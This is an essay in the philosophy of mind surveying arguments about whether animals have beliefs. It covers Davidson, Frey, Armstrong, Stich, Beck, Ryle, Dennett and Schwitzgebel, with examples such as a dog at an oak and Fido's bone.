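On the most demanding interpretation, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can represent the world wrongly, as children show by passing false-belief tests. Most psychologists think that children don't understand this until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and nobody seriously doubts that they have beliefs, so premise 2 is false. If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, as some newer tests suggest, then premise 3 is false instead.

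On the least demanding interpretation, a creature needs only to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks that babies and monkeys can do this. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. The babies looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Roskies takes this to show that they were surprised, more than a year before they developed language. On this interpretation, then, premise 3 is false.

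She also considers an intermediate interpretation, on which a creature has the concept if it can ascribe mental states to itself and others. Some primates seem to keep track of what their rivals can see, which would again make premise 3 false. Roskies concedes there is no compelling evidence that animals ascribe *beliefs* to others, as opposed to simpler states. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to do this to have beliefs of its own.

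According to Roskies, the argument seems convincing because readers switch between two interpretations of "the concept of belief". A believer plausibly must have some grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, and a full understanding of false belief plausibly requires language. But the conclusion follows only if "the concept of belief" means the same thing in both premises.

Davidson could reply that the babies' longer looks in Wynn's experiment don't show that they thought they had been wrong, which is what he means by surprise. The babies noticed a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw, but a thermostat also responds to a mismatch between the room's temperature and its setting. This reply is fair and makes premise 3 more plausible.

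But it also makes premise 2 less plausible. If surprise requires the thought that one was wrong, the coin example shows that anyone who is surprised has the concept of belief, but not that every believer can be surprised. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and goes to dig by the fence might simply have stopped believing that the bone was where it first dug. To show that the dog never believed this, Davidson needs to explain why a creature must be able to think about its mistakes in order to make them.

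Davidson interprets Malcolm as holding that a creature thinks that p if it is aware that p, but has the thought that p only if it is aware that it is aware that p. Davidson says this is close to his own distinction between believing that p and believing that one believes that p. Malcolm thinks only the second requires language, whereas Davidson thinks both do.

In *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, Pompe-Alama suggests that people overestimate the role of language in thinking because they are preoccupied with how it feels to have thoughts. Malcolm made a similar diagnosis, but it fits Davidson less well, since Davidson explicitly denies that all thinking is self-conscious.

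### The heat-seeking missile

Davidson associates one obvious objection to lingualism with Jonathan Bennett. The objection is that ascribing beliefs and desires to animals works, which seems to justify saying that dogs have beliefs. We can often explain what a dog does by saying what it wants and thinks, and sometimes we can predict what it will do next. We also have no other practical, general way of explaining animal behavior.

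Davidson accepts that it justifies the practice, but not that it makes the reports true. He imagines someone who watches a heat-seeking missile follow an airplane and doesn't know how such missiles work. This observer may have no better explanation than that the missile wanted to destroy the airplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. He might be justified in saying this, but he would be mistaken. In Davidson's better explanation, the desire and the belief belong to the engineers, who designed the missile to move that way because they had them.

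So a report about the dog could be useful and reasonable without being true. The people at the window would be ascribing to it a richer pattern of attitudes than its behavior requires, because they have no simpler way to make sense of what it does.

Davidson points out that most animals behave in a much wider range of ways than a missile does, and so are more like us, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do. The observer's explanation of the missile fails because a better one replaces it, but no better explanation has replaced ours of the dog. The example therefore shows that a belief report can be useful without being true. It gives us no reason to think that reports about dogs are false, so Davidson has to rely on his other arguments for that claim.

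Davidson seems to have been a lingualist who knew that he had not proved lingualism. Diana Couto proposes a more charitable reading, on which he never meant to deny that animals think, only that we could ever confirm that they do. He does repeatedly say that his considerations fall short of a proof. But "Rational Animals" states as its thesis that a creature without language cannot have a thought, and this is a claim about the creature, not about our evidence.

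### Frey on beliefs, desires and interests

R. G. Frey, an American moral philosopher, drew a practical conclusion from a different argument for lingualism. In *Interests and Rights: The Case Against Animals* (1980) he replied to philosophers who argue that animals have moral rights because they have interests. Being well oiled is good for a tractor, and in that sense is in its interest, but nobody thinks tractors have rights. Frey concluded that the interests relevant to rights must involve wanting things, and he argued that animals don't want anything.

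1. A creature has interests of the relevant kind only if it has desires.
2. It has desires only if it has beliefs.
3. To believe that p is to hold the sentence "p" true.
4. A creature without language cannot hold a sentence true.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs, no desires and no interests of the relevant kind.

Frey supports premise 2 with the example of a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. The collector would not want one if he did not believe that his collection lacks one. Frey bases premise 3 on his view that the collector believes the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" to be true. Likewise, he thinks that anyone who says the cat believes the door is locked is saying that the cat holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. In a passage that MDWiki's *Raymond Frey* quotes, he writes that he sees "no reason whatever" to credit the cat with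 entertaining declarative sentences, and he says the same about human infants.

In another passage from the book, reproduced in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey complains that his critics have misunderstood him and insists that animals can suffer and are therefore conscious. He says animals lack the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own. When a cat burns its paw on a stove and pulls the paw away, most of us would say that it wants the pain to stop, but Frey's argument has the awkward implication that the cat suffers without wanting anything.

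Someone could reply that this desire is simple and involves no belief. Frey considered a similar suggestion about a dog that simply wants a bone, and asked whether the dog is aware that it wants the bone. If it is, it has the self-consciousness that Frey denies to animals. If it isn't, all its desires are unconscious, which he thought made no sense. But a creature can consciously want a bone without being aware *that it wants* the bone. It only needs to be aware of the bone, and perhaps of hunger.

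Premise 3 is the weakest part of Frey's argument. He arrives at it by noticing that a declarative sentence follows "believes that" and treating this sentence as what the believer holds true. Malcolm rejected this step from grammatical form to psychological reality in the case of the man and his keys. If Malcolm is right, Frey has no argument that animals lack beliefs, and so none that they lack desires or interests. Malcolm's objection is much weaker against Davidson, who never assumes that the object of a belief is a sentence.

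Premise 3 has other problems. A German who speaks no English can believe that the door is locked, although he has never held the English sentence "The door is locked" true. Frey could answer that he holds true a German sentence with the same meaning. But then the German and an English speaker who shares his belief have in common the meaning of their sentences, and Frey needs a further argument that nobody can believe that the door is locked without a sentence that means it. The premise also threatens an infinite regress. If believing that the door is locked is believing that the sentence "The door is locked" is true, then this second belief must be a belief about another sentence, and so on. Frey can stop the regress by saying that holding a sentence true is not a belief, but he then has to explain what it is.

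Tom Regan gave another reply in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that if nobody can have beliefs before having a language, it is hard to see how children could ever learn one. When a father holds up a ball and says "ball", his daughter will learn the word only if she believes he is talking about the ball. She must therefore have some beliefs before she has words for them. MDWiki reports a similar argument that humans could not have developed language without already having some beliefs.

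Frey could answer Regan with Davidson's view that the early stages of learning a language need no beliefs. A child makes a sound, adults reward it, and the child becomes more likely to make it again in similar situations. In a remark that Couto quotes, Davidson compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow, since neither the tub nor the learner masters a concept as a result. On this account, belief and language develop together, and Regan is wrong to assume that one must come first.

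This answer explains how a child might learn to make the right noises, but it explains less well how she works out what her father means. She has to look where he is looking and connect the word with the ball rather than with his hand. Davidson would call this discrimination rather than belief. But if discrimination can guide her attention, produce expectations and change when she gets things wrong, it explains much of what we ordinarily explain by ascribing beliefs to people. A dog that hunts for a cat seems to have this kind of discrimination too.

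## Armstrong, Stich and Beck: whether the dog has a belief we cannot put into words

Davidson asked whether the dog at the oak thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and doubted that the question makes sense. A realist about the dog's beliefs can reply that the question makes sense but is hard to answer. On this view, the dog has a belief with a definite content, and we use "the cat is up the tree" only to indicate which belief it is. We know roughly what the belief is about, but not how the dog thinks of the cat or the tree.

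### Armstrong's proposal

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong took this view in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He described beliefs about particular matters of fact as structures in the believer's mind that represent or "map" reality. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stich quotes at length what the book says about dogs and then criticizes it.

Suppose we say that a dog believes his master is at the door. According to Armstrong, we are claiming that the dog has a belief of the form R(a,b), where

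- a is a canine concept that picks out the same individual as our phrase "the dog's master",
- b is a canine concept that picks out the same thing as our phrase "the door", and
- R is a canine concept that applies to the same pairs of things as our word "at", or to much the same pairs.

The dog might recognize his master by smell and have no idea that anyone owns him. This doesn't matter as long as his concept and our phrase refer to the same man.

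The report is therefore transparent. Armstrong thought that opaque reports are more fundamental because they give the actual content of the belief. A transparent report lets us talk about a belief without saying exactly what its content is, which is useful when we don't know the content. He thought we don't know the content of dogs' beliefs, and that animal psychologists might need generations of work to discover it.

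This would explain how a report can be true of a dog that lacks our concepts. It would also mean that we have trouble with Davidson's question because we lack knowledge that research could in principle provide.

### The department chairman and the giant panda

Stich first objects that no English construction works as Armstrong requires. A transparent report lets us swap names and descriptions of the same thing, but Armstrong's analysis also lets us swap co-extensive predicates, which are predicates that apply to exactly the same things. It requires only that the dog have *some* concept that applies to the same pairs of things as "at", so we could report the belief equally well with any other expression that applies to those pairs.

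Stich gives a counterexample. Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. Suppose that, by coincidence, the people who are going to audit Jones's class are exactly the people who have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. If we could freely swap co-extensive predicates, it would follow that Jones believes that the chairman has witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. But this doesn't follow on any reading of the English sentence. The invalid pattern is

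S believes that Pa.
For every x, Px if and only if Qx.
So S believes that Qa.

So Armstrong is wrong about what people mean when they say that a dog believes something. Stich considers this a fairly superficial problem, because Armstrong could concede the point and introduce a new verb that does allow the swaps. Stich defines one for him, "believes*":

"S believes* that R(a,b)" is true if and only if there are expressions a′ and b′ that denote the same things as a and b, and a predicate R′ that applies to the same, or nearly the same, things as R, such that "S believes that R′(a′,b′)" is true on its opaque reading.

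Jones does believe* that the chairman has witnessed the birth of a panda. This is harmless, because "believes*" is a technical term that nobody has to apply to Jones. It is meant to let us say something true about the dog before we know his exact concepts.

### Fido's concept of a bone

Still, "the dog believes* that his master is at the door" is true only if some opaque report about the dog is true. Stich argues that psychologists could study the dog indefinitely without finding a true one.

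Stich's example is Fido, a dog who will do all his tricks for a bone but refuses dog biscuits. Since Fido can tell bones from most other things, Stich grants that he has a concept of some kind. But it isn't our concept of a bone, because Fido ignores very large and very small bones and some fake ones would fool him. Suppose psychologists had a complete list of the shapes, textures and organic molecules that set off his response, so that he responds to an object as he does to a bone when, and only when, it has the properties P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ.

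When someone puts a bone with these properties in front of Fido, he tenses with anticipation. We know everything about when Fido responds, but we still have no that-clause for his belief. We can't say he believes that there is a bone in front of him, because he lacks our concept of a bone. Saying he believes that there is an object in front of him with properties P₁ to Pₙ is even worse, since nobody could believe that without knowing a lot of geometry and organic chemistry.

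Stich concludes that the difficulty comes from how we assign contents. We are comfortable ascribing a specific belief to someone only if we can assume he has a broad network of related beliefs much like ours. Davidson also requires a background of related beliefs, but he requires most of them to be true, while Stich requires them to be shared. On Stich's view, if Fido has no false beliefs about bones but lacks most of ours, we still have trouble saying what he believes. More research on Fido will not remove the difficulty, because it will not make his beliefs more like ours.

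This is a good argument against the claim that psychologists will one day give us the right that-clause, but a weaker one against the claim that Fido's belief has a definite content. The definition of "believes*" requires an *expression* for each of the dog's concepts, whereas Armstrong spoke of canine concepts, which may have no expression in any language. He could say that the report is true if the dog has a belief made up of suitable concepts, even if no one has words for them. He would then have to give up hope of an accurate opaque report in English.

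### The buried bone and the moot question

Stich discusses Armstrong to resolve a dilemma. Suppose Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes outside and paws at the spot. There is a good case both for and against the claim that Fido believes a bone is buried there.

The case for animal beliefs starts from how we explain human behavior. A man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, while eating salty potato chips, he wants a beer and goes to the refrigerator. We explain this by a rough theory on which perception produces beliefs, deprivation produces desires, and beliefs and desires together produce action. Beliefs also produce further beliefs. If Fido believes that scratching at the door will make his master open it, and that he can reach a bone once it is open, he may infer that scratching will get him the bone. Stich thinks we have much the same reasons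 to apply this theory to dogs as to people. Scientists might one day explain what dogs do without mentioning beliefs, but given our evolutionary links with other animals, it would be remarkable if their theory could not be adapted to people too. So if people have beliefs, higher animals probably do as well.

The case against animal beliefs is that we can't say what animals believe. Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in the body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He can't tell a real bone from realistic plastic coated in flavored soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not ascribe beliefs about bones to a person who was so incurably ignorant about them. Fido is just as ignorant about meat, yards and burying, so we can't ascribe to him any part of the belief that a meaty bone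 is buried in the yard. And it seems absurd to explain his digging by a belief that nobody can state.

Someone could accept all of this except the last step, and say that Fido has beliefs whose contents we can't specify. Stich takes this reply seriously. If we had to be able to specify the content of every belief, a scientist of the distant future who taught a theory unlike anything we know would express no beliefs. Whether a state is a belief would also depend on how much the creature resembles us, and a science of behavior has no use for that distinction.

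But allowing beliefs whose contents we can't specify is also awkward. We normally say that Jones's belief is true if and only if the sentence after "Jones believes that" is true. We have no such sentence for Fido, so Stich sees no obvious way to say when Fido's belief would be true. That also makes it hard to call Fido's inferences rational, since good inferences generally lead from truths to truths.

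Stich thinks the ordinary concept of belief combines a causal role with an expressible content. The people we usually talk about have states with both, so we have never had to decide which matters more. An animal's state may have only the causal role, and the concept doesn't settle whether such a state is a belief. Stich therefore considers the question of whether animals have beliefs moot as it stands, and he ends by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He does expect that a scientific psychology would do best to drop the requirement of content.

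However, we may be able to say when Fido's belief is true even if no that-clause expresses it. If his master has secretly moved the bone, Fido digs in the wrong place and his belief is false. A chemist can say what makes a toddler's belief about water true, using words the toddler has never heard. Similarly, the psychologists might say that Fido's belief is true if something with properties P₁ to Pₙ is under the spot where he digs, without implying that he knows any chemistry. So his belief may have a content even if we can't express it.

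### Four explanations

Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, assumes that animals have inner states with contents, and that these states help explain what they do. He also accepts that we cannot currently put those contents precisely into words. This combination is puzzling because we can usually report what other people think. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, sets out the four explanations Beck considers.

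One possible explanation for why we cannot put animals' thoughts into words is that researchers have not had enough time. Beck replies that forty years of work have taught us a lot about animal cognition but have brought no substantial progress toward sentences that capture what animals think.

Another is that animals can't tell us. But according to Danón, Beck thinks other evidence can replace testimony. To find out whether a man prefers pears to apples, we can ask him, or offer him both several times and see which he takes. In a short 2019 article in The Conversation, *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, Beck adds the example of Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language. Learning it didn't settle what she was thinking, because researchers then had to work out what her words meant.

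A third explanation is that the contents of animals' thoughts are unfamiliar to us. As Danón reports, Beck compares us to a student who first hears a physics teacher talk about inertia, and to a historian who tries to understand what Aristotle meant by *psyche*. Both struggle at first but succeed with enough study. Beck also cites the psychologist Susan Carey's evidence that people and some other species share innate systems for representing such things as objects and agents. If so, the contents of animals' thoughts may not be so unfamiliar.

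Beck favors the remaining explanation, that animals think in a nonlinguistic format, where a format is a way of encoding information. You can use either a map or a list of directions to get to the station, but the two have different kinds of parts and combine them in different ways. The Conversation article uses the *Mona Lisa* to show why a difference of format makes translation difficult. We can say that the painting depicts a woman who is smirking slyly, but there are countless ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. We could instead list the color of every pixel, but that would be a set of instructions for reproducing the painting, not a description of what it depicts. Similarly, a list of the keystrokes needed to type a newspaper's front page is not a translation of the news.

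In his Conversation article, Beck claims that animals' thoughts have a different kind of structure from our sentences, but he does not claim that animals think in pictures. He takes from Quine the idea that we can translate the sentences of a foreign language largely because we can match its words with ours. If nothing in an animal's thought matches our words, we can report the thought only approximately.

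### Fodor's inner language

Jerry Fodor's hypothesis implies the opposite about format. On his account, a creature believes that p if it has an inner sentence that means that p, stored in the right way. The parts of this sentence are concepts, which combine according to rules like those of grammar. If dogs think in such sentences, the dog at the oak has one symbol for the cat, another for the tree and a third for the relation between them. Armstrong's R(a,b) could almost be a transcription of this sentence. To report the dog's belief, we would translate the sentence into our own language, and any remaining difficulty would probably come from unfamiliar contents.

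On Fodor's account, if a dog has separate symbols for Rex, the cat and chasing, and can think that Rex is chasing the cat, it should also be able to think that the cat is chasing Rex. The full requirement is that a thinker can recombine its concepts in every way that makes sense, which Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. According to Danón, Beck believes that animals' thoughts do not meet this constraint because they have an analog format.

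The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* mentions that in 2012 Beck used pigeons' ability to compare quantities to argue for nonconceptual content. To see how such an argument can work, suppose that an animal represents quantities by something like the level of liquid in a tube, and can distinguish two levels only if they are far enough apart. It can represent ten as fewer than twenty, and nineteen as fewer than forty, but not nineteen as fewer than twenty. An animal with a separate symbol for each number and another for "fewer than" could represent all three equally easily.

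This counts against Fodor's account of how such an animal represents quantities, but a dog might represent cats and trees in a different format. People probably use more than one format too. Danón accepts that animals don't seem to meet the stronger versions of the generality constraint, but she would still credit them with concepts of some kind if they come close enough.

A difference in format would help explain some of our mistakes about animals. Danón describes a dog that notices another dog is about to attack it. If we say "he thinks that dog is angry", we suggest that he has a concept of anger that he could also apply to a cat or a person. But he might be responding to a particular combination of posture, sounds and smells, no part of which means "angry" by itself. Similarly, if we say that a chimpanzee thinks another is his superior, we easily assume that he could also think the other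 is *not* his superior, but it is controversial whether pictures and maps can represent negation at all.

Danón argues, however, that format cannot be the whole explanation. The word "woman" leaves out a lot of what the *Mona Lisa* depicts, but it fits the painting exactly. With animals, even very general words seem to fit badly. When Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played the cries of an absent young vervet monkey from a hidden loudspeaker, its mother tended to look toward the sound or approach it, while other females looked at the mother. These females presumably know nothing about birth or descent, so "that's her child" seems a poor description of what they thought. "Relative" is more general, but it still implies blood ties. So Danón thinks the monkeys' thoughts differ from ours in content as well as in format.

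Danón also doubts the example of the historian. Following Daniel Dennett, she distinguishes *expressing* a content from *describing* it. A scholar can describe what Aristotle meant by *psyche* in long notes that compare it with our own concepts, but may never find a phrase that expresses it. If so, scholars' success with Aristotle does not show that we can always express unfamiliar contents.

This is a fair criticism of Beck, but the comparison with the painting is less convincing. The *Mona Lisa* depicts a woman partly because the people who look at it have the concept of a woman. Nobody interprets a monkey's inner states in this way. And anyone who agrees with Glock that a creature can have a simple concept without all the connections ours has can say that the monkeys do think of the two as mother and child, in a limited way.

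### What would show that the dog's belief has a definite content

So far, the only evidence that Fido's belief has a definite content we can't express is that we keep failing to express one. But we would also fail if the belief had no definite content. We can look at the *Mona Lisa* and see what our description leaves out, but we can't look at Fido's belief, so we need some other reason to think there is more to it than we have reported.

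Fido's mistakes could provide one kind of evidence. The list of properties P₁ to Pₙ covers everything that sets off his response, including the properties of plastic bones that fool him. If he believes only that something with those properties is in front of him, he is right about the plastic bone, but if his belief is about real bones, he is wrong. Suppose he bites the plastic bone, drops it, and from then on sniffs similar objects before picking them up. This would suggest that he had taken it for something it turned out not to be. If he keeps gnawing it contentedly, we have no reason to say that he made a mistake.

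Experimenters could further narrow down what Fido was looking for by separating properties that usually go together. They might bury a rope that tastes of meat in one place and a bone with no taste in another, let Fido find both, and see which place he returns to. If he returned only to the rope, that would count against the idea that he was looking for something hard to gnaw.

The pattern of what an animal can and cannot do would be evidence about the format of its representations. Suppose a psychologist thinks an animal represents quantities by something like the level in a tube. If she correctly predicts which new pairs of quantities it will confuse, and the predictions of rival theories are wrong, she would have good reason to believe that the animal's inner state has a fairly definite content. She could describe that content with a diagram or an equation. It would be inexpressible only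 in the sense that no that-clause has quite the same content.

But the tests might always leave several candidates. Perhaps nothing Fido does, and nothing in his brain, settles whether he was looking for food or for something to chew. It is hard to see what would then make a realist right to insist that one of these is still the exact content of his belief. It would be more plausible that Fido's belief is less specific than either description. Armstrong would then be wrong that the belief has an exact content for psychologists to discover, but he could still be right that we can truly say what a dog believes without sharing its concepts.

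## Ryle, Dennett and Schwitzgebel: belief as a disposition or a pattern

Armstrong, Fodor and Beck assume that if the dog at the oak believes something, a state inside the dog carries the content of that belief. Other philosophers think that "he thinks the cat is up the tree" describes how the dog acts and would act, and perhaps how it would feel. The case for this view starts from the fact that people do and believe many things without having the relevant propositions in mind.

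### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked "the intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about what to do and then put it into practice. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player must run through the relevant rules and maxims before she moves. Ryle's main objection is that if this were true, nobody could act intelligently at all.

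1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So to consider the proposition intelligently, the agent must first intelligently consider another proposition, about what to consider.
4. Considering that proposition intelligently requires considering yet another, and so on without end.

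Since people do act intelligently, premise 1 is false.

Suppose a man sees someone drowning. He knows thousands of maxims, including some about cooking, and it would be silly to consider a recipe now. Picking out the relevant maxim takes intelligence, so according to the legend he must first reflect on how to pick it. He must then apply the maxim to this river and this swimmer. That also takes intelligence, which is why a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a bad general. A defender of the legend might say that people consider these propositions too quickly to notice, but the regress arises however fast each step is.

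In some of Ryle's examples, the person has no proposition to consider. A witty person can't state the rules for making good jokes, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. Ryle thinks that when we say a skilled person is "thinking what he is doing", we are describing one activity done in a particular way, not two activities. For example, a clown who falls over skilfully does not perform a second, hidden act of being skilful.

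Suppose a pawn attacks a chess player's bishop, and she moves the bishop to safety without interrupting her conversation. We might say "she thought the pawn was going to take it". The regress shows that she could have moved intelligently without first considering any proposition. But it does not by itself show that our report is true, because she might have acted from skill without believing anything about the pawn. Ryle thought that when we call people shrewd or careful, we credit them with abilities rather than knowledge of particular truths.

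The regress doesn't rule out inner states either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted that if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to Ryle's questions, "I am in trouble". But a mechanism can use a stored representation without considering how to use it. A pocket calculator follows its program without needing another program for how to follow programs. If something similar happens in the chess player's brain, a representation of the pawn's threat could guide her hand without her considering anything. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, draws a similar lesson from a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A thinker cannot replace all its rules of inference with beliefs, because it would then need further beliefs about what follows from those beliefs, and so on. At some point it must draw the conclusion without a further belief about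 what follows.

### Zebras in overcoats

Tacit beliefs are better evidence about belief reports, because we clearly do ascribe beliefs in these cases. In Daniel Dennett's example, which is similar to the one about the planets, most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although they have never considered it.

Representationalists, who think beliefs are stored representations, can say that people derive this belief too from what they have stored about wild animals and clothes. So the example is evidence against the idea that each belief has its own stored representation, but not against stored representations in general.

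Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, argues that defenders of this explanation concede more than they realize. In his example, Cynthia has four bottles of beer in her refrigerator. Suppose her beliefs about the beer vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possible values for each. That gives a billion beliefs, and if she stored even 1 percent of them, she would have ten million representations about the beer. A belief with its own stored representation would therefore be very unusual.

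The representationalist could say instead that a person believes whatever they can quickly derive from something they have stored. But this attributes too many beliefs to people. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't believe it until they have added the digits. Schwitzgebel uses Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it. Before adding the digits, most people are only disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

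Someone could use Audi's distinction to defend the link between belief and occurrent thought by saying that people are only disposed to believe the claim about zebras until they consider it. But the zebra case differs from the arithmetic case in other ways. A tourist on safari would be astonished to see a zebra in an overcoat, and she relies on zebras not wearing them when she scans the plain for stripes. Before doing the sum, she would not be surprised to hear that 112 is divisible by 3, and nothing she does depends on its being indivisible by 3. It is natural to say that she already has the belief about zebras because it already affects what she would do and feel. Some philosophers go further and say that having the belief just is having such dispositions.

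### The intentional stance

Dennett approaches belief by asking how we predict what things will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and the thing's physical state, as when we predict a branch will break under the snow. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as it should, as when we predict a match will light if we strike it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what information it has and what it wants, and predict that it will do whatever is most reasonable given both.

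For example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its brain or training. We assume that it believes there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. We also assume that it can infer from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" that it had better not go left. Dennett agrees that it would be bizarre to imagine a mouse contemplating truths of logic, but we can make the same prediction if we say that the mouse follows a rule of inference rather than that it believes a logical truth.

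Dennett calls anything whose behavior we can predict in this way an intentional system. He stresses that by this definition an intentional system need not *really* have beliefs. We could call what we ascribe to the mouse "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict that it will go right.

We also say very little about what is inside the mouse. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) illustrates this with Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally's program gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. If we ascribe all of Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots, we will predict their actions equally well. So a system need not contain a separate state for each belief we ascribe to it, as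 with Dennett's chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" although nothing in it represents that goal. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) treats it as characteristic of Dennett to deny that beliefs must be internal states that help to cause behavior.

### Real patterns

Stich calls Dennett's early view instrumentalist because it treats beliefs as "idealized fictions" that help us predict actions. An instrumentalist can recommend saying that a mouse believes there is a cat to the left without holding that the mouse really has this belief.

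In "Real Patterns" (1991) Dennett gave beliefs a firmer status. He argued that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, on this view, to the equator. We say something true about the Congo's position when we say it is on the equator, even though no red stripe runs through the country. In the encyclopedia's example of a belief, Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. A physicist would find little in common between these movements, but we see what connects them when we say that she believes a hurricane may be coming.

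On this view, the report about Malcolm's dog is true if it captures such a pattern in what the dog does and would do. Two ways of ascribing beliefs may fit the pattern equally well, and Dennett then denies that there is a fact about which is correct. If nothing Fido does settles whether he is looking for food or for something to chew, neither description is more correct than the other.

Dennett and Malcolm agree that a cat can believe there is a mouse in the hole without having an inner state that is this belief. But in his later essay, Malcolm identified the belief with the cat's behavior in its circumstances, and he thought that we respond to animals directly instead of forming hypotheses about them. For Dennett, a belief report is part of a strategy for predicting behavior, and we can predict behavior only by combining beliefs with desires. He can therefore say that two dogs both think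 the cat went up the oak, even if one barks at the tree and the other has no interest in cats.

Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour risks circularity. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he thinks it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume that he thinks it is raining and that the tree will shelter him. Dennett answers that people and animals generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Natural selection makes this a reasonable assumption, since creatures that were usually wrong about food and danger would not have survived long.

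### Matching a profile of dispositions

Other philosophers identify beliefs with dispositions. On the traditional version of this view, to believe that p is to be disposed to act as though p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard objections. One is that what people do also depends on their other attitudes, as with the man under the tree. The other is that some beliefs hardly show in behavior. In 1937, a citizen of Moscow who thought Stalin's purges were wrong would have had good reason to hide it.

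Eric Schwitzgebel avoids both objections by allowing a wider range of dispositions, which he describes partly in terms of other mental states. On his account, to believe that p is to match, closely enough, the profile of dispositions that we associate with believing that p. Some are dispositions to behave, such as Cynthia's disposition to walk to the refrigerator when she wants a beer. Others are cognitive, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, and others are dispositions to have certain feelings. If Cynthia opened the refrigerator and saw no beer, she would feel surprised, not just look surprised. The man in Moscow has his belief partly because of the disapproval he feels and what he says silently to himself.

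People can match a profile to a greater or lesser extent, so they can partly believe something. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, considers a parent who sincerely says that children's emotional health matters more than their grades, but is generally more heartened by good grades than by signs of emotional health. Such a parent might not have the belief he professes, or might be in what Schwitzgebel calls an "in-betweenish" state. Gradual forgetting produces similar cases. A man might be able to pick out his old roommate's surname from a list but not recall it when asked. We can say exactly what he can and can't do, and Schwitzgebel would say that there may be no further fact about whether he still believes that this was the roommate's name.

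A representationalist who thinks that a belief is normally either stored or not stored must explain these cases differently. She could say that the parent fully believes what he says but that habits and emotions from another source control his reactions, and that the man has stored his roommate's name but has trouble retrieving it. These explanations are reasonable, and psychologists might find evidence for them. But even when we know how both men would act, reason and feel, we still hesitate over what to say they believe, and the reason doesn't seem to be that we lack information about their brains.

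Schwitzgebel's view is further from Malcolm's than Dennett's is. On his view, a cat that has left the mouse hole to sleep can still have a belief about the mouse, because it keeps its dispositions while it sleeps. Some of these may be dispositions to feel surprise or disappointment, so the belief is not just behavior, even in a broad sense. Schwitzgebel also takes no position on the cat's inner workings, whereas Malcolm denied that the belief is an inner source of what the cat does. The dog at the oak would match only part of the profile of a person who thinks a cat is up a tree. It barks and waits, but it will not answer questions or conclude that someone should fetch a ladder. Schwitzgebel can therefore make sense of the answer Stich took from his young son, that animals have beliefs a little bit.

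### Whether dispositions explain behavior

Explaining behavior by dispositions can seem empty. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that a sleeping powder works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Similarly, if believing that the cat is up the oak consists in being disposed to bark at the oak and do similar things, then saying that the dog barks because of its belief seems to mean only that it barks because it tends to. According to Dennett, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that claims about beliefs are empty in this way, because people can make them fit whatever happens.

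Dennett's example of a mouse suggests that we can't so easily make a belief report fit whatever an animal does. Suppose an experimenter rewards a mouse with food until it reliably takes four steps forward and presses a bar with its nose. She then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse has learned only a series of movements, it will take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. If it wants food and thinks that pressing the bar will produce some, it will take a fifth step. We can therefore use the belief report to predict what the mouse would do in a new situation, and we could find out that the report is wrong.

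Dennett concedes that explanations in terms of belief are "vacuous as psychology", because they take for granted the rationality that psychologists should explain. He predicts that if we asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. We learn nothing from this prediction about how mathematicians multiply, and it would hold equally well for any Martians we could talk to. Dennett says that a theorist who ascribes beliefs or messages to part of a system assumes intelligence that she must later explain, by showing how simpler mechanisms without intelligence do the same work.

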